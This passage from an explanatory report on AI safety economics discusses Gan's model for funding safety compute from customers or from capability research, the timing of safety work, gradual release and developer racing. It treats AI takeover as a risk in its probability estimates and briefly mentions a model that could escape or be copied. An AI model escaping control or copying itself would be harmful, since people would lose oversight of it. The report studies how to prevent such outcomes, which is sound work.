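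Customers may also be waiting for more compute. Gan assumes that once the period ends, the developer no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its chips. If all of the freed chips can serve customers, the customers' share of compute rises to 95%, and each month of delay postpones that increase. If customers can use no more than 45%, delay only makes them wait for the better quality of the finished models.

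The next table compares slowing progress with cutting services as ways to raise safety's share of compute by one percentage point from 14.8%. Services are measured on Gan's index, on which customers would receive 31.3 units over the 18 months at full speed.

| | Customers pay | Capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the end of the period | None | 0.11 months |
| Cut in the total danger, H | 0.033 | 0.041 |
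| Services lost if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Services lost if they can use none of it | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Cut in H per unit of services, if they can use all of it | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Cut in H per unit of services, if they can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking the compute from research removes about 25% more danger in both cases than taking it from customers. It is still the worse choice if the freed chips can serve customers, because they then lose so much from the delay. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute. The compute for safety should come from customers when their share is above that level, and partly from capability research when it is below.

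It's unclear which side of the threshold a real developer would fall on. Anthropic has a single pool of compute and unmet demand, which suggests that customers could use the freed chips. But the company also warns in its share filing that it may be left with poorly suited infrastructure if its needs change.

### Buying safety early

The timing of safety work matters more than where its compute comes from, at least under the 11.5% limit. If customers give up most of their compute early, the probability of catastrophe is 51% instead of 57.7%. The safety share starts above a third and returns to 5% halfway through the capability gains.

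Early safety work protects against more of the danger. Customers also lose less when the developer diverts compute to safety early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. A much simpler rule does nearly as well. If the developer uses about 26% of its compute for safety until it is 30% of the way to the final capability, and 5% after that, the probability is 52%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the best result by less than one further percentage point.

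Waiting may be better than starting early if safety researchers can learn much more from stronger models. In Gan's main scenario, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period before that gain could outweigh the reasons for starting early.

### What Anthropic's accounts imply

If capability research initially uses more than 64% of a developer's compute, the compute for safety should come from that research rather than from customer services, however much compute customers can use. This is because taking one percentage point from a large research share slows progress less than taking it from a small one.

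According to Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at most 38% of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Other uses therefore took at least 62% in 2025 and 73% in the first half of 2026. The 2025 minimum is just below the 64% threshold and the 2026 minimum is well above it, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should now fund extra safety by slowing capability research.

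But the 73% also includes safety work, free users and the company's own use of its models. If those took up a tenth of all compute, the research share would be 63%, and the answer would again depend on whether customers could use the freed chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, which matches Gan's main scenario. The same rule could therefore require Anthropic to slow its research and OpenAI to limit its service to customers.

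If the regulator allows customers to lose more than about 30% of their services, part of the sacrifice should come from capability research even if customers can use every freed chip, because customers then have so little compute left that each further unit is very valuable to them. Capability research should also contribute in more cases if the value of extra services falls faster than a square root implies, and short-run evidence on how customers respond to prices suggests that it does.

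### The starting risks are assumptions

The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, not Gan's estimate. In the lower-risk case, the risk falls from 25%, a 2022 forecast of the probability of an AI takeover by 2100, to 14%. A starting risk of 5% would fall to 2.6%. The policy removes nearly half of the total risk in each case because Gan holds the productivity of safety research fixed.

That productivity comes from the group's other judgement, the fall to 40%, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. If safety research were only a quarter as productive and the models were just as dangerous, the probability of catastrophe would be 98% at full speed. A constant safety share of 14.5%, close to the most that customers can fund, would lower it only to 97%. The model also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. If the danger instead continued in full until further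 research reduced it, the same share would lower the probability from nearly 100% to 99%.

The comparison between customers and research holds when the starting risk changes, since the 63.5% threshold is the same whether that risk is 5% or 90%. But the fall from 75% to 51% is only as credible as the assumptions behind it about danger and safety research.

A government could still use the model to check whether the sacrifice is worthwhile. Suppose all developers' AI services over the 18 months would be worth $1 trillion to customers. Losing 11.5% of that value would cost $115 billion. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious value of $6.5 trillion per percentage point of risk reduction, the loss is justified if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.018 percentage points. Gan's policy lowers a starting risk of 5% by more than a hundred times that amount. The policy would therefore be worthwhile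 even if safety research were far less productive than Gan assumes, provided that losing control of AI would be as deadly as the catastrophe Shulman and Thornley consider.

### When faster progress lowers the risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) challenges the idea that slower progress is safer. It distinguishes the two kinds of risk that Gan later adopted. One kind lasts as long as the world stays at a certain level of technology, such as having nuclear weapons but no reliable defence against them. If the risk is 1% a year, a stage that lasts 20 years carries a total risk of about 18%. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the stage to ten years and reduces the total to about 10%.

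Stopping progress altogether would be the worst choice in this model, because the yearly risk would never reach zero and a catastrophe would eventually happen. As growth makes people richer, they also become willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk can rise at first and later fall, even if every new technology is dangerous.

Faster progress doesn't reduce the danger of the steps themselves. If a laboratory will run ten risky experiments, running them sooner leaves the total risk the same. A newer version of the argument, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay aimed at executives, adds that faster growth raises this risk if running more experiments at once makes each of them more dangerous. This might happen if one safety team had to supervise them all. In a 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above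 zero and may be high.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up all technology together, including protective technology such as vaccines. They also give an example in which only the dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. A race to build more capable AI could resemble that example more than a balanced speed-up.

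In Gan's model, slowing capability research keeps the world exposed to risk for longer but also gives safety researchers more time. At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, the benefit of the extra time is more than five times the harm from longer exposure. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as that, the harm outweighs the benefit, and slowing capability research makes a catastrophe more likely unless the compute it frees does enough good elsewhere.

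Delay also prolongs dangers unrelated to AI, if advanced AI would help to remove them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1% and raise the risk from natural catastrophes by only 0.0001%. The paper cites a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, which adds little risk for a year's delay. The case for delay would hold even if the 1% were a hundred times too high, but not if delay did nothing to make AI safer.

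### Releasing AI gradually

A government can slow AI progress without pausing it. According to Gan's summary, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that people should adopt a technology gradually when society learns about its risks over time. Jones adds that the case for delay depends on some of the harm being irreversible.

For example, suppose a new AI system is worth $1 trillion if it is safe, including $100 billion in the first year, but has a 10% chance of being harmful and causing $2 trillion of permanent damage if released to everyone. Immediate release has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 trillion − 0.1 × $2 trillion = $700 billion. Suppose the developer instead releases it to a tenth of users for a year, and this trial reveals whether it is harmful. Society then loses $90 billion of benefits if the system is safe, but suffers only $200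 billion of damage if it is harmful. Gradual release has an expected value of 0.9 × $910 billion − 0.1 × $200 billion = $799 billion.

If people could repair most of the damage from a harmful system, so that its full release cost only $200 billion, immediate release would be better, at $880 billion against $817 billion. Joshua Gans instead assumes that people learn about the harm by using the technology, and concludes that faster adoption is generally better because they learn sooner.

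Neither a gradual release nor the trials that Guerreiro and colleagues propose offer much protection against a model that could escape or be copied. The safety work on such a model would have to come before its first release.

### When rivals are racing

Competition can also lead developers to choose speed even when they would prefer to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and a catastrophe is more likely when it does.

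Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose from building the technology. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. Suppose the winner gains 5 and every firm expects to lose 10 from the danger if anyone races. Even the winner ends up at −5, so all the firms would prefer that nobody raced. But a firm that stays out while a rival races ends up at −10, whereas one that joins with an even chance of winning expects 2.5 − 10 = −7.5. It would still join if doing so made the race more dangerous and raised the expected loss to 12, because 2.5 − 12 = −9.5 is still better than −10.

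A developer that slows its research alone therefore puts itself at a disadvantage that it would avoid if all developers slowed together. This may explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A company can also help by committing to a slower, safer approach, but only if its rivals believe the commitment. In the model, the rivals then slow down too, and all the companies can be better off.

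Giving developers fewer resources doesn't always make them safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always speed up development, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, each can use some of the extra resources for safety, so the risk may fall. In that case, a tax on compute could increase the risk, as Jensen and colleagues also found for different reasons. A government could also build advanced AI itself and put safety first, which may encourage private developers to be more careful.

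*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead a developer to release a system too early or too late. The developer may rush to gain an advantage, especially when rival systems are similar, or may wait for a rival to go first and reveal the dangers. A regulator who required every developer to wait would then delay the benefits without learning anything more about the risk.
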